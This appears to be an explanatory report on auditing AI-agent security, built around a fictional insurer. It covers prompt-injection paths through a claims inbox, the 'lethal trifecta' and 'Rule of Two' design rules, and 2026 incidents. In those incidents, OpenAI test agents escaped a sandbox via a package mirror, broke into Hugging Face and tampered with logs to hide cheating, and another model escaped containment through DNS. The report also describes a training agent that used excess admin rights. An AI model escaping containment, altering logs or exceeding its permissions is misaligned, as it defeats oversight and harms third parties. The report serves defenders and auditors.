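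In an extreme case, another 70 agents might run on personal accounts that neither of the insurer's searches could find. The counts would still be 120, 90 and 60, so the formula would still give 180. But the true total would be 250, and the insurer would be missing 100 components instead of 30.

A third search helps because testing whether two sources depend on each other requires at least one more source, but it cannot reveal components that all three searches miss. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much the choice of sources matters. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while the software that carried the logs crashed and restarted, then estimated how many actions no log had captured. The true number was known, so the estimate could be checked.

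With two activity logs and a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting all of those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300. With only the two activity logs, which the same outages had damaged, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates were on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, and the output included no warning.

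Theodoro counted actions, not components, and used one test system, so the percentages don't carry over to an inventory, but the reason for the failure does. Two searches that both depend on the company's login system are a poor pair, and combining expense claims with a device scan would be better. Once the insurer has cleaned up mismatched names, it should treat 30 as a probable minimum. If every agent must get its credential from a single issuer, the issuer's list is a better count of those agents than any estimate.

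### Computing what an outsider can reach

The finished map is a graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a component, and each arrow shows that one component can influence another. If an assistant reads an inbox, the arrow runs from the inbox to the assistant, because text in the inbox can affect what the assistant does. If the assistant changes a record, the arrow runs from the assistant to the record. A program that can use an account has an arrow to that account, and the account has arrows to everything it is allowed to change.

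A short procedure then finds everything an outsider can affect:

1. Mark every place where an outsider can put text or files.
2. Follow each arrow that leaves a marked point, and mark where it leads.
3. Repeat until nothing new turns up.
4. Look among the marked points for effects that matter, such as a payment, a changed claim or data leaving the company.

The computer needs to follow each arrow only once, so searching a map with thousands of components takes seconds. If it also records which arrow led to each component, it can print the full path.

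In the insurer, the procedure starts with an email from a stranger.

| Connection | Why somebody approved it |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet to the claims inbox | Customers have to be able to write in |
| Claims inbox to claims assistant | The assistant needs to read emails, and reading changes nothing |
| Claims assistant to the tool that changes claims | The assistant is the insurer's own program and has a certificate |
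| The tool to the claims database | Changing claims is what the tool is for |

The customer service team approved the reading, and the claims department approved the changes. Both decisions were reasonable, since reading looks safe if the assistant can do nothing else, and making changes looks safe if only staff tell the assistant what to do. Together, the two approvals let anyone with an email address try to redirect a payout.

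The insurer can block this path by requiring customers to log in to the website and confirm any change of bank account. The assistant can still update the rest of the claim. OpenAI calls the worst thing an agent can cause before another independent decision its "maximum completed effect". With the confirmation step, that no longer includes a stolen payout, although a false entry elsewhere in the claim remains possible.

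An auditor should delete an arrow from the graph only when a check like this one blocks it. A filter that looks for malicious instructions does not qualify. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a 2025 paper in which researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adjusting their attempts as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

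The graph also shows paths that run through storage, such as the one from the test environment through the package mirror and a coding agent to a developer's machine.

A path on the graph shows that an attack is permitted, but only a test can show whether it works. Some paths will be impossible because of a condition the map leaves out. The search also cannot find paths through any of the 30 missing components. Even so, a real map will probably produce more paths than anyone can examine, so the insurer will have to rank them.

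### Two rules for spotting dangerous paths

You can recognise some bad combinations without a computer. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to send the data out. An email tool can supply all three by itself, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send replies. Data can also leave in less obvious ways, such as when the agent loads an image from a web address or shows the user a link to click.

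The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison acknowledged that November. The claims assistant would pass the test if it could not send anything outside the company, but a stranger's email could still make it change a bank account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes that hole. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

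- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The name comes partly from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser project. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes its rule that code should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

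The claims assistant has all three of Meta's properties. Removing A would mean ignoring emails from strangers, and removing B would mean keeping the assistant away from claims, so in practice the insurer has to restrict C. Meta also allows an agent to switch which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because any malicious text it picked up on the web is still in its input.

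An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. Meta warns that the rule does not deal with mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The properties must also be labelled accurately. The insurer might say that its coding agents lack property A because they install libraries only from an internal mirror, but any machine on the network can upload to that mirror. The internal coding agent in Meta's example avoids this problem by filtering all its data according to who wrote it. The insurer cannot do the same while the mirror doesn't record who uploaded what.

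A chain of agents can defeat the rule even when the labels are right. Suppose the insurer splits the claims assistant in two. The first agent reads emails and writes a summary into a notes file, so it has A and a limited form of C, but no access to claims. The second agent reads the notes and changes claims, and its designers count the notes as trusted because they come from inside the company. Each agent has only two properties, but if the first copies the stranger's instruction into the summary, the instruction still reaches the database. A reviewer should therefore count the properties along the whole path from the email to the claim, and treat anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

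## Where gaps have been found

In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, the most consistent weakness is credentials that several programs share, that never expire, or that any program on a machine can read. Internal services that an isolated environment shares with the rest of the organisation appear less often, but the best-documented incident so far depended on one. Thousands of model servers and tool servers on the internet answer requests from anyone, although many probably hold nothing of value. An organisation with more paths on its map than it can examine can use this evidence as a first guess about where to look, but much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or are describing their own failures.

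### The package mirror at OpenAI

The fictional insurer's package mirror closely resembles a real case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, so it ran them without some of the usual safeguards. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that in this case had no direct internet connection. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package mirror that could reach the internet. The isolation depended on the mirror doing nothing except supplying packages.

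Many of the agents shared a credential for the mirror that let them write files as well as download them. In May, agents that couldn't finish their tasks began leaving notes for one another there, which required no hacking. They also found flaws in the mirror that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI had several chances to notice this activity.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
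|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Agents kept their access to the mirror. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to agents using the mirror as a message board and a way into the network. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After the mirror crashed, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, withdrew the shared credential from new work and blocked the known flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
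| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity activity connected with the mirror. | OpenAI stopped the test and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. |

The July repair worked for about a day. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, mainly through previously unknown flaws in the mirror. The responders had fixed the flaw they found but left the sandboxes dependent on the mirror. OpenAI removed the mirror from that environment only after the alert of 19 July.

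This was a misplaced control. On 9 July, OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, but the agent then went through the mirror. An auditor who asked whether callers could reach the internet by another route would have had to examine the mirror, even without knowing of any flaw in it.

The reason three warnings did not stop the tests is less clear. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand why it mattered. The staff on call in June may also have mistaken a real warning for normal activity because the agents scanning a network were in a hacking test.

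### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was behind the attack, describes it from the victim's side. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploaded datasets. From there the intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, it took under 13 hours to get from the first code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

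The processing machine was handling files from strangers, and Hugging Face has since closed the flaws that let a dataset run code. But the damage spread so far because of the credentials the machine could reach. GitGuardian also mainly blames standing credentials. The company sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in saying this, but Hugging Face's account supports it.

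Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face has since arranged for severe alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. OpenAI's alert came eleven days after its agents regained internet access. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights how OpenAI discovered its own role in the intrusion. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, and Hugging Face had already revoked them.

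### Controls that fail together

OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Each security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls, some to prevent an attack, some to detect it and some to limit the harm.

Whether controls fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose two controls each fail against one attack in ten. If they fail independently, both fail against one attack in a hundred. If both rely on the same mirror and fail only when it does, both fail against one attack in ten. An organisation that counts its layers of defence without checking what they have in common can easily underestimate by a factor of ten how often they will all fail.

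Monitoring can share a weakness with the systems it watches. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. The tool still raised the alarm on 19 July. But an attacker who holds a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with it, so an auditor should treat those credentials as part of the control.

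Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the missed warnings of May and June. These admissions are more believable because they embarrass the company, but OpenAI may have left out other warnings or never found them.

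### An audit of nine agents

The clearest evidence about credentials inside an ordinary company comes from Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*. Maiti is a vice-president at a healthcare technology company that ran nine AI agents, each on its own virtual machine. On 11 March 2026 an audit program, itself an AI agent, logged in to all nine and checked four things:

- whether settings files and command histories contained exposed keys
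- who could read the files that held credentials
- whether security settings matched across the machines
- whether every agent had the current rules against prompt injection

Maiti rated four of the audit's findings as high severity. One machine had 12 keys in a single start-up file, including keys for the company's code host and its model provider. On the same machine, any program could read the file holding all the agent's credentials. A second machine had the same problem with its credentials file, and a third had an exposed key for the model provider. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day. Four medium findings, about settings files and tokens in the working folders of the second and third machines, were still open when Maiti wrote. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

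The company had already tightened access to credential files in its standard machine image on 16 February, but two machines had a readable credential file more than three weeks later. A rule in the standard image is evidence only of how new machines are set up, so somebody has to check the old ones.

Every high and medium finding concerned stored credentials, but much of the audit consisted of looking for them. It did not test what each key could do or attack any of the agents. Even on the six clean machines, the company had not yet isolated its agents in sandboxed containers or restricted each agent to a list of approved destinations. Both measures were still part of a planned migration. Maiti describes 90 days of hardening, but the dated steps run only from 3 February to 9 March. The findings are still specific enough to be useful, and other organisations could easily repeat the search.

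### Agents with more access than the task needs

The shared credential at OpenAI is one example of excess permission, since an agent that installs packages has no need to upload anything. OpenAI describes another from training. An agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the web page had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, and used them to change the time. No attacker was involved, and the agent received a reward for finishing, which encourages the same behaviour in future.

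People can exploit an AI agent's excess access without technical skill. Maiti summarises a two-week test by Shapira and colleagues, who put agents with unrestricted command access into a live laboratory. The agents ran file commands for people who were not their owners and disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to them.

Few reliable counts of excess permissions exist. The closest evidence is a Cloud Security Alliance survey from April 2026, in which 82% of enterprises reported unknown AI agents in their systems and 65% reported an agent-related incident in the previous year. TechInformed, which reports these figures, notes that Token Security commissioned the survey. Token Security sells products for managing agents' identities, so it benefits from alarming results. The answers also reflect only what respondents believed or were willing to report, and "incident" can cover anything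 from a data leak to a deleted test file. The survey is fair evidence that security staff keep finding agents they had not approved, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents do harm.

### Model servers that answer anyone

Most scans for open model servers look for Ollama, a free program for running models on your own hardware. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Counts of open Ollama servers range from about 1,000 to 175,000, largely because the methods differ.

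Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a query that Cisco Talos had run seven months earlier on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* left out machines that offered more than 45 services each, because many of those were probably decoys meant to attract attackers. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives another count. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted every machine that SentinelLABS and Censys saw at least once in 293 days of scanning.

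| Who counted | When | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, according to Insecure Stack | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys | About September 2025 | About 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Insecure Stack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 |

SentinelLABS saw 36% of the machines in the highest count only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. That core is much closer in size to the other recent counts.

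Insecure Stack attributes the 22-fold rise on Shodan partly to better indexing and partly to real growth. The number of servers probably did grow, but by far less than 22-fold. Censys had already found about 10,600 servers at roughly the time the Shodan query returned 1,139, so Shodan was evidently missing most of them.

An open server is not always usable. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports that 57% of a sample of 384 Ollama services answered a chat request without asking for a credential. SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts it studied advertised tool calling, but a host can advertise it without having any tool connected. And 56% of the hosts were on the kind of telecom networks that serve homes, so many probably belong to hobbyists.

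Security companies also make broader claims that are harder to use. In an article for The Hacker News (2026), Intruder describes a search of two million hosts and calls AI infrastructure more exposed than any other software it has investigated. Intruder sells scanning, and the comparison depends heavily on which other software it had looked at.

### Tool servers that answer anyone

Tool servers matter more than bare model servers because they can read records and take actions. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents. When sent the standard opening message, 7,973 responded correctly. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, and another 29% relied on a fixed key or token, which anyone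 who steals it can keep using.

In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to be internal. It held more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

The remaining 30% used OAuth, a standard way to let one program use part of an account on another service without the password. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of these servers and found at least one flaw in each. That result probably overstates the problem, because they tested only servers that let new client programs register automatically, and 115 of the 119 had a flaw connected with that feature. They also had to leave out 316 servers because of strict company access controls.

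In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) describes a smaller scan that looked more closely at what the servers do. It combined eleven sources in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and sent test requests to 414. The tests uncovered 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the software's maintainers. Padilla's headline figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so this is not the share without authentication, although the paper treats it that way in places. Only one run counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, and it found 106 among 464, or 23%.

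The two studies put the share of wide-open tool servers at 41% and 23%. They drew on different sources, and neither sample is random, so the difference may mean nothing.

Padilla also found that 193 of those 464 servers were gone three days later, including only 9 of the 41 that looked most dangerous. An organisation that scans its own addresses once a month will miss many short-lived servers, though the riskier ones seem to stay up longer.

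### Third parties, start-up checks and logs

Third-party integrations are weak where permission passes from one company to another. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 logged in to an outside service on the user's behalf, and 18 had flaws in how they connected the two logins. In one case, an attacker who got a user to click a link could have taken over the user's account.

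Other people's carelessness can also give attackers a way in. The OpenAI agents used 14 Hugging Face credentials found in a public dataset. They also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left without authentication, and used it as a base for the attack. Neither owner was involved in OpenAI's tests.

There is less evidence about permission checks that happen only at start-up. Zhou and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that tool servers commonly store the result of one authorisation and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them. Padilla asked servers for their list of tools twice to test for a related weakness, in which a server changes its tools after the agent has accepted them. The results don't show how common this weakness is, because Padilla counts it together with other kinds of tampering, which affected 47 of the 414 servers in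 total.

Logs that an agent can alter are a known problem at AI developers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The 7% figure and OpenAI's statement may refer to different records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report, from May 2026, on 44 incidents at four AI developers in which agents deliberately acted against their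 users' intentions. Some of those agents also tried to hide what they had done.

Maiti's audit agent can log in to all nine machines, but it cannot edit or delete the cloud provider's record of its administrative actions. This is a better arrangement, but it may still leave a gap because the agent has permission to configure audit logging. A careful auditor would check whether it could switch off any of the other logs.

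### How far the pattern carries over

Incidents become evidence only when somebody notices and publishes them. The OpenAI agents crashed a server, scanned a network and broke into a company that was watching for intruders. If the insurer's claims assistant changed the wrong claim because its role was too broad, there might be no alert. GitGuardian, despite its commercial interest, points out that there are only a few publicly confirmed cases of this class, and warns against assuming that a new kind of incident is a likely one.

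The agents' behaviour is also less likely to recur in an ordinary company than the weakness they exploited. They were in a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents with the instructions and software OpenAI gives customers attacked infrastructure less than 1% as often. So the insurer's coding agents are unlikely to attack the package mirror unprompted. But the mirror would be just as open to a human intruder or to an agent that had read a malicious instruction.

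That reassurance could also go out of date. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, said that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that the models' capabilities had changed.

Internet scans have a simpler bias. They cannot reach systems behind a firewall, so they would miss the insurer's claims database and package mirror. But they show that people often leave authentication off when they set up a server, and there is little reason to think people are more careful on an internal network, where a missing login seems to matter less.

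The fleet audit did look inside a company, but only one. Three of the nine machines it covered had serious findings. Even if those nine had been a random sample of all agent machines, the 95% confidence interval for the share with serious findings would run from about 7% to 70%, which is too wide for budgeting.

An organisation can therefore use the list of places to look, but not the rates. For each place, the table gives a reasonable guess and the measurement that should replace it.

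| Place | Starting guess | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | At least one machine has a key that other programs can read. | Where every key is, what it can do and when it expires |
| Agent permissions | Agents can do more than their tasks need. | The permissions each agent has, compared with those it used last month |
| Model and tool servers | Somebody has left a test server open. | Which servers answer a request that carries no credential, from outside and from inside |
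| Shared internal services | An isolated environment shares at least one service with other systems. | Everything that environment can reach, and what those services can reach in turn |
| Third-party integrations | Permission is loosest where it passes between companies. | What each integration can do, and whether its access ends when the contract does |
| Checks at start-up | The evidence is too thin for a guess. | Whether a call still succeeds after someone withdraws the caller's permission mid-session |
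| Logs | An agent can alter records on its own machine. | Whether the agent's account can edit, delete or switch off any log |

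## Testing the assumptions behind a control

A control can be set up exactly as its designers intended and still fail because it depends on a condition that nobody checked. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in a restricted training environment found a way to contact a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

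The monitor's alert was useful only if something then stopped the run, and that step failed. An auditor who checked only the monitor could have found nothing wrong. An assumption test tries to show that a condition the control depends on is false.

### Writing the conditions down

A simple way to find the conditions is to take one control and complete the sentence "This control holds only if ..." as many times as possible. Suppose the insurer plans to deal with a misbehaving agent by revoking its credential. That will cut the agent off only if:

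- every service the agent can reach checks whether the credential is still valid
- no service goes on using an approval that it stored earlier
- the agent has no second credential, such as a key in a file or the password to a shared account
- any sub-agents it created lose their access too
- services refuse requests when they cannot reach the system that records revocations
- someone on duty has the authority to revoke the credential and knows which one it is.

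Organisations can easily overlook whether an agent checks authorisation again for each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical support agent that sorts customers' tickets and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over that component. The agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, which the agencies call stale "allow" decisions, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

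Each condition should be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. An auditor can test "only if the claims database refuses connections that bypass the gateway" by attempting such a connection, but "only if the network is secure" is too vague to test.

It also helps to have someone who didn't build the control complete some of the sentences. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) observes that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions an organisation's leaders did not anticipate or had "forgotten" they were making. The people who built a control are probably the most likely to have forgotten the assumptions behind it.

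### Choosing which conditions to test

The list of assumptions soon grows too long to test in full. Assumption-based planning (ABP), a method from the research organisation RAND, offers a way to shorten it. James Dewar, who wrote a book on the method, calls it a "post-planning tool" in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* (2009), meaning that people use it to test and improve a plan they already have. That suits auditors, who usually arrive after the control is in place.

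The method has five steps, as Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out:

1. Identify the assumptions in the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is starting to fail.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly if it were false, according to a newsletter essay also called *Assumption-Based Planning*. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false. The management site Mind Tools gives the example of a plan that relies on certain people, where the load-bearing assumption is that they will be available.

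For the insurer's revocation plan, the choice might look like this.

| Revocation works only if ... | If that is false | What the insurer knows |
|---|---|---|
| every service checks that the credential is still valid | The agent keeps its access to any service that doesn't | Nobody has tried it, and the claims database accepts the assistant's account directly |
| the agent has no second credential | The agent carries on under another name | The last search for stray keys was five months ago |
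| someone on duty may revoke it | The agent keeps running while staff look for a manager | The rota names someone on weekdays only |
| each service's clock is right | A credential lasts a minute or two longer than it should | The cloud provider sets the clocks, and staff check them daily |

The insurer should test the first three. It can test the clocks later, because a small error would do little harm and there is recent evidence that they are right.

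The last three steps of Dewar's method apply to conditions that the insurer cannot settle permanently. A second credential could appear at any time, so a sensible signpost is an alert whenever anyone creates a key for an agent. A shaping action would be to issue all agent credentials from one place. As a hedge, the insurer could wait a day before sending money to a newly changed bank account, to give staff time to reverse a false change.

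The method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the plan is to succeed, which helps the insurer because it has no reliable failure rates. Dewar writes that the method's purpose is to make an organisation confront its uncertainties honestly. Its weakness is that someone has to think of an assumption before anyone can rank it.

### Examine, interview, test

NIST's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, gives an assessor three methods. They support different conclusions, and organisations often treat them as interchangeable.

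**Examine** means studying documents, settings, records and equipment. An assessor could read the revocation procedure, look at the identity system's settings and find the record of the last revocation. This can establish that the insurer has a procedure and that a setting had a certain value on a certain day. It also takes little enough work to use on all 150 of the insurer's known AI components. But the assessor hasn't seen the system carry out what the setting specifies.

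An assessor can **interview** staff to learn what they believe, what they would do at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and which steps they skip because they take too long. If two engineers disagree about who has the authority to revoke a credential, the assessor has found a problem that was probably not in any document. An interview cannot establish that revocation works, because even confident engineers may be wrong.

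**Testing** means having a mechanism or a person carry out an action under stated conditions and comparing the result with what should have happened. For example, an assessor revokes a credential and then tries to use it. Only a test can establish that a service refuses the revoked credential, but the result covers only the conditions tested. An assessor who tries one service still knows little about the others.

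NIST therefore has assessors choose an assessment's depth (how rigorous it is) and coverage (how much it takes in), each at one of three levels: basic, focused or comprehensive. Assessors record each point as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A "satisfied" based on reading a procedure is much weaker than one based on 20 refused calls, so an organisation that keeps only the finding loses most of the information. The insurer should record the method and date beside every finding.

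### When every component works

A control can fail even when every component works. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require a reboot. The agent, the update tool and the servers all work, but the control relied on the assumption that nobody able to switch off the updates would have a reason to.

To find problems like this, the agencies recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering for which they refer readers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst treats safety as a matter of control, and asks how a person or program could give a harmful command even though the equipment is sound. There are four steps:

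1. List the losses to avoid, and the conditions that could lead to them. For the insurer, one loss is a payout to a thief, and one such condition is that the claims assistant can change bank details while it acts on a stranger's text.
2. Draw who controls what, with the commands each controller gives and the information it gets back.
3. For each command, work out when giving it, or failing to give it, would be dangerous.
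4. Work out what could lead to each of those cases, including a controller's mistaken belief about what is going on.

The third step uses four standard cases. Here they are for an order to halt the claims assistant.

| Case | How it could happen at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order when it is needed | The engineer on call takes an alert for a routine exercise |
| Someone gives the order when it does harm | A false alarm stops all claims on the day after a storm |
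| The order comes too late or in the wrong sequence | The engineer halts the assistant after the payment has left |
| The halt ends too soon | A scheduler restarts the assistant before anyone has found the cause |

OpenAI ran into the first and last of these in the July 2026 incident, when on-call staff let a test continue and engineers later resumed testing before closing every way out.

The insurer can write down another condition for each row. For instance, the halt works only if the engineer can tell an exercise from an attack and nothing restarts the agent automatically, and the insurer can test both conditions.

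The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, an extension that covers deliberate attacks, and CAST, a companion method that investigators use after an incident to find its causes in the system as a whole. They argue that analysing components separately is not enough for agents, because risks often come from interactions. The reasoning is persuasive, but the agencies give no results from using these methods on agents, so a reader cannot tell from the guidance how many more problems an organisation would find. A full analysis also takes a lot of work, so the insurer could start with the two commands that matter most to it, the halt order and the change of bank details.

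### Breaking something on purpose

Chaos engineering means deliberately introducing a fault to see whether a system copes. Netflix popularised the idea with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random so that its engineers would build services that could survive the loss. In security chaos engineering, the fault is one that a security control should catch or withstand.

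Suppose the insurer wants to know what its gateway does when it cannot check a caller's identity. The engineers first write down their prediction that the gateway will refuse everyone. They agree on who can call off the experiment and when. Then they disconnect the gateway from the identity system for two minutes and send the gateway some requests. Afterwards, they restore the connection and compare the results with their prediction.

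When the identity system doesn't answer, a gateway that refuses all requests fails closed, and one that lets them through fails open. Somebody may have chosen to let the gateway fail open years ago for a good reason, such as keeping claims moving during an outage. An attacker who can overload the identity system would then get past the gateway without stealing credentials. An assessor who reads the gateway's rules could easily miss this, because the rules describe what happens when the identity system answers.

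The same approach can test people. The insurer's engineers could fill a copy of the database with invented customers, give a dummy agent a role that covers every claim in it, and time how long it takes somebody to notice that the role is too broad. If nobody notices within a week, a real mistake of that kind might also last at least a week.

The main danger is that the experiment causes the outage it simulates. A gateway that fails closed is secure, but it stops customers from filing claims. The insurer should therefore start with a copy of the system. A copy often has different settings from the original, so a control that passes there could still fail on the live system. The engineers should eventually repeat the experiment on a small part of the live system at a quiet hour.

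The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and they list chaos testing as one way to test agents. A chaos experiment can show whether an agent does stop. The result is easy to interpret because the engineers know exactly what fault they introduced, but the experiment won't reveal an attack that none of them thought of.

### Six tests for the insurer

These tests check the conditions that the insurer's other controls rely on most. Each has a yes-or-no answer, and an engineer could run most of them in an afternoon.

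| Question | How to find out | Right answer | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every service refuse a revoked agent? | Revoke a test agent's credential while it is working, then use the credential on each service it could reach | Yes | The time of the revocation, and each service's own record of the refusal |
| Does an expired permission still work? | Grant a permission for ten minutes, keep the session open and try again after eleven | No | The grant with its expiry time, the late request and the response |
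| Does the model server answer a caller that skips the gateway? | Send a request straight to the server, first with no credential and then with a test copy of the assistant's | No | Both responses, and the server's connection log |
| Can the test environment reach anything outside? | Set up a server on the internet and try to contact it by every available route, including the package mirror | No | The list of routes tried, and the outside server's log |
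| Can an agent write to its own log? | Use the agent's account to add, change and delete a marked entry, and to switch logging off | No | The refused attempts, and an untouched copy of the entry stored elsewhere |
| Does a halt order stop an agent within 60 seconds? | Give the agent a long, harmless task and order a halt without warning the staff on duty | Yes | The times of the order, the last model output and the last tool call |

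Before each test, the engineer should confirm that the action the control is meant to block works when it is allowed. If the service is down, every call will fail, whether or not the agent's credential has been revoked. So the test agent should make a successful call, have its credential revoked, and then make the same call again. Similarly, the engineer should check that an ordinary office computer can reach the outside server, because otherwise the server's log could be empty even if the control doesn't work.

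The engineer should also test the agent's account with a script instead of asking the agent to misbehave. If the agent declines to edit its log, that is evidence of how the model behaves, but the account may still have permission to edit the log. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which a script won't do.

For the fourth test, "every available route" has to include the domain name system (DNS), which turns names like example.com into network addresses. Many organisations block web traffic from an isolated environment but leave DNS working, so a program can still send out a message by hiding it in a name it looks up. The OpenAI model used DNS to reach its chatbot in September.

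The 60-second limit in the last test is a choice. At 60 claims a minute, a runaway assistant could read 60 more claims before the halt took effect. The insurer may accept that for reading, but the assistant could change a bank account in less than a minute, so the halt order cannot replace the check on bank details. The engineer should record the last tool call separately from the last output because a program the agent has already started may keep running after the model stops.

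A failed test is immediately useful, but a pass is good evidence only for the service tested and the day of the test, so the insurer should repeat the test whenever something on its list of conditions changes. For example, a new service may not check for revoked credentials even if all the old ones do.

### Controls that share a cause of failure

Controls that pass their own tests may still fail together. In the earlier comparison, two controls that each fail 10% of the time would both fail 1% of the time if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they always failed together. Real controls usually fall between these two cases.

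Suppose a tenth of each control's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage of the identity system that both rely on. The shared cause then disables both controls 1% of the time. Each also fails by itself 9% of the time, and those failures coincide 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of the time. The total is:

0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, or about 1.8%

A small shared cause can nearly double the rate at which two controls fail together. Reliability engineers calculate this with the beta-factor model, where β is the share of each control's failures that have a common cause. If each control fails at rate p, both fail together at a rate of βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 10%, that rate is 1% if the failures are independent and 1.81% if β is 10%.

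| Share of failures with a common cause | Both controls fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| A tenth | 1.8% |
| Three tenths | 3.5% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

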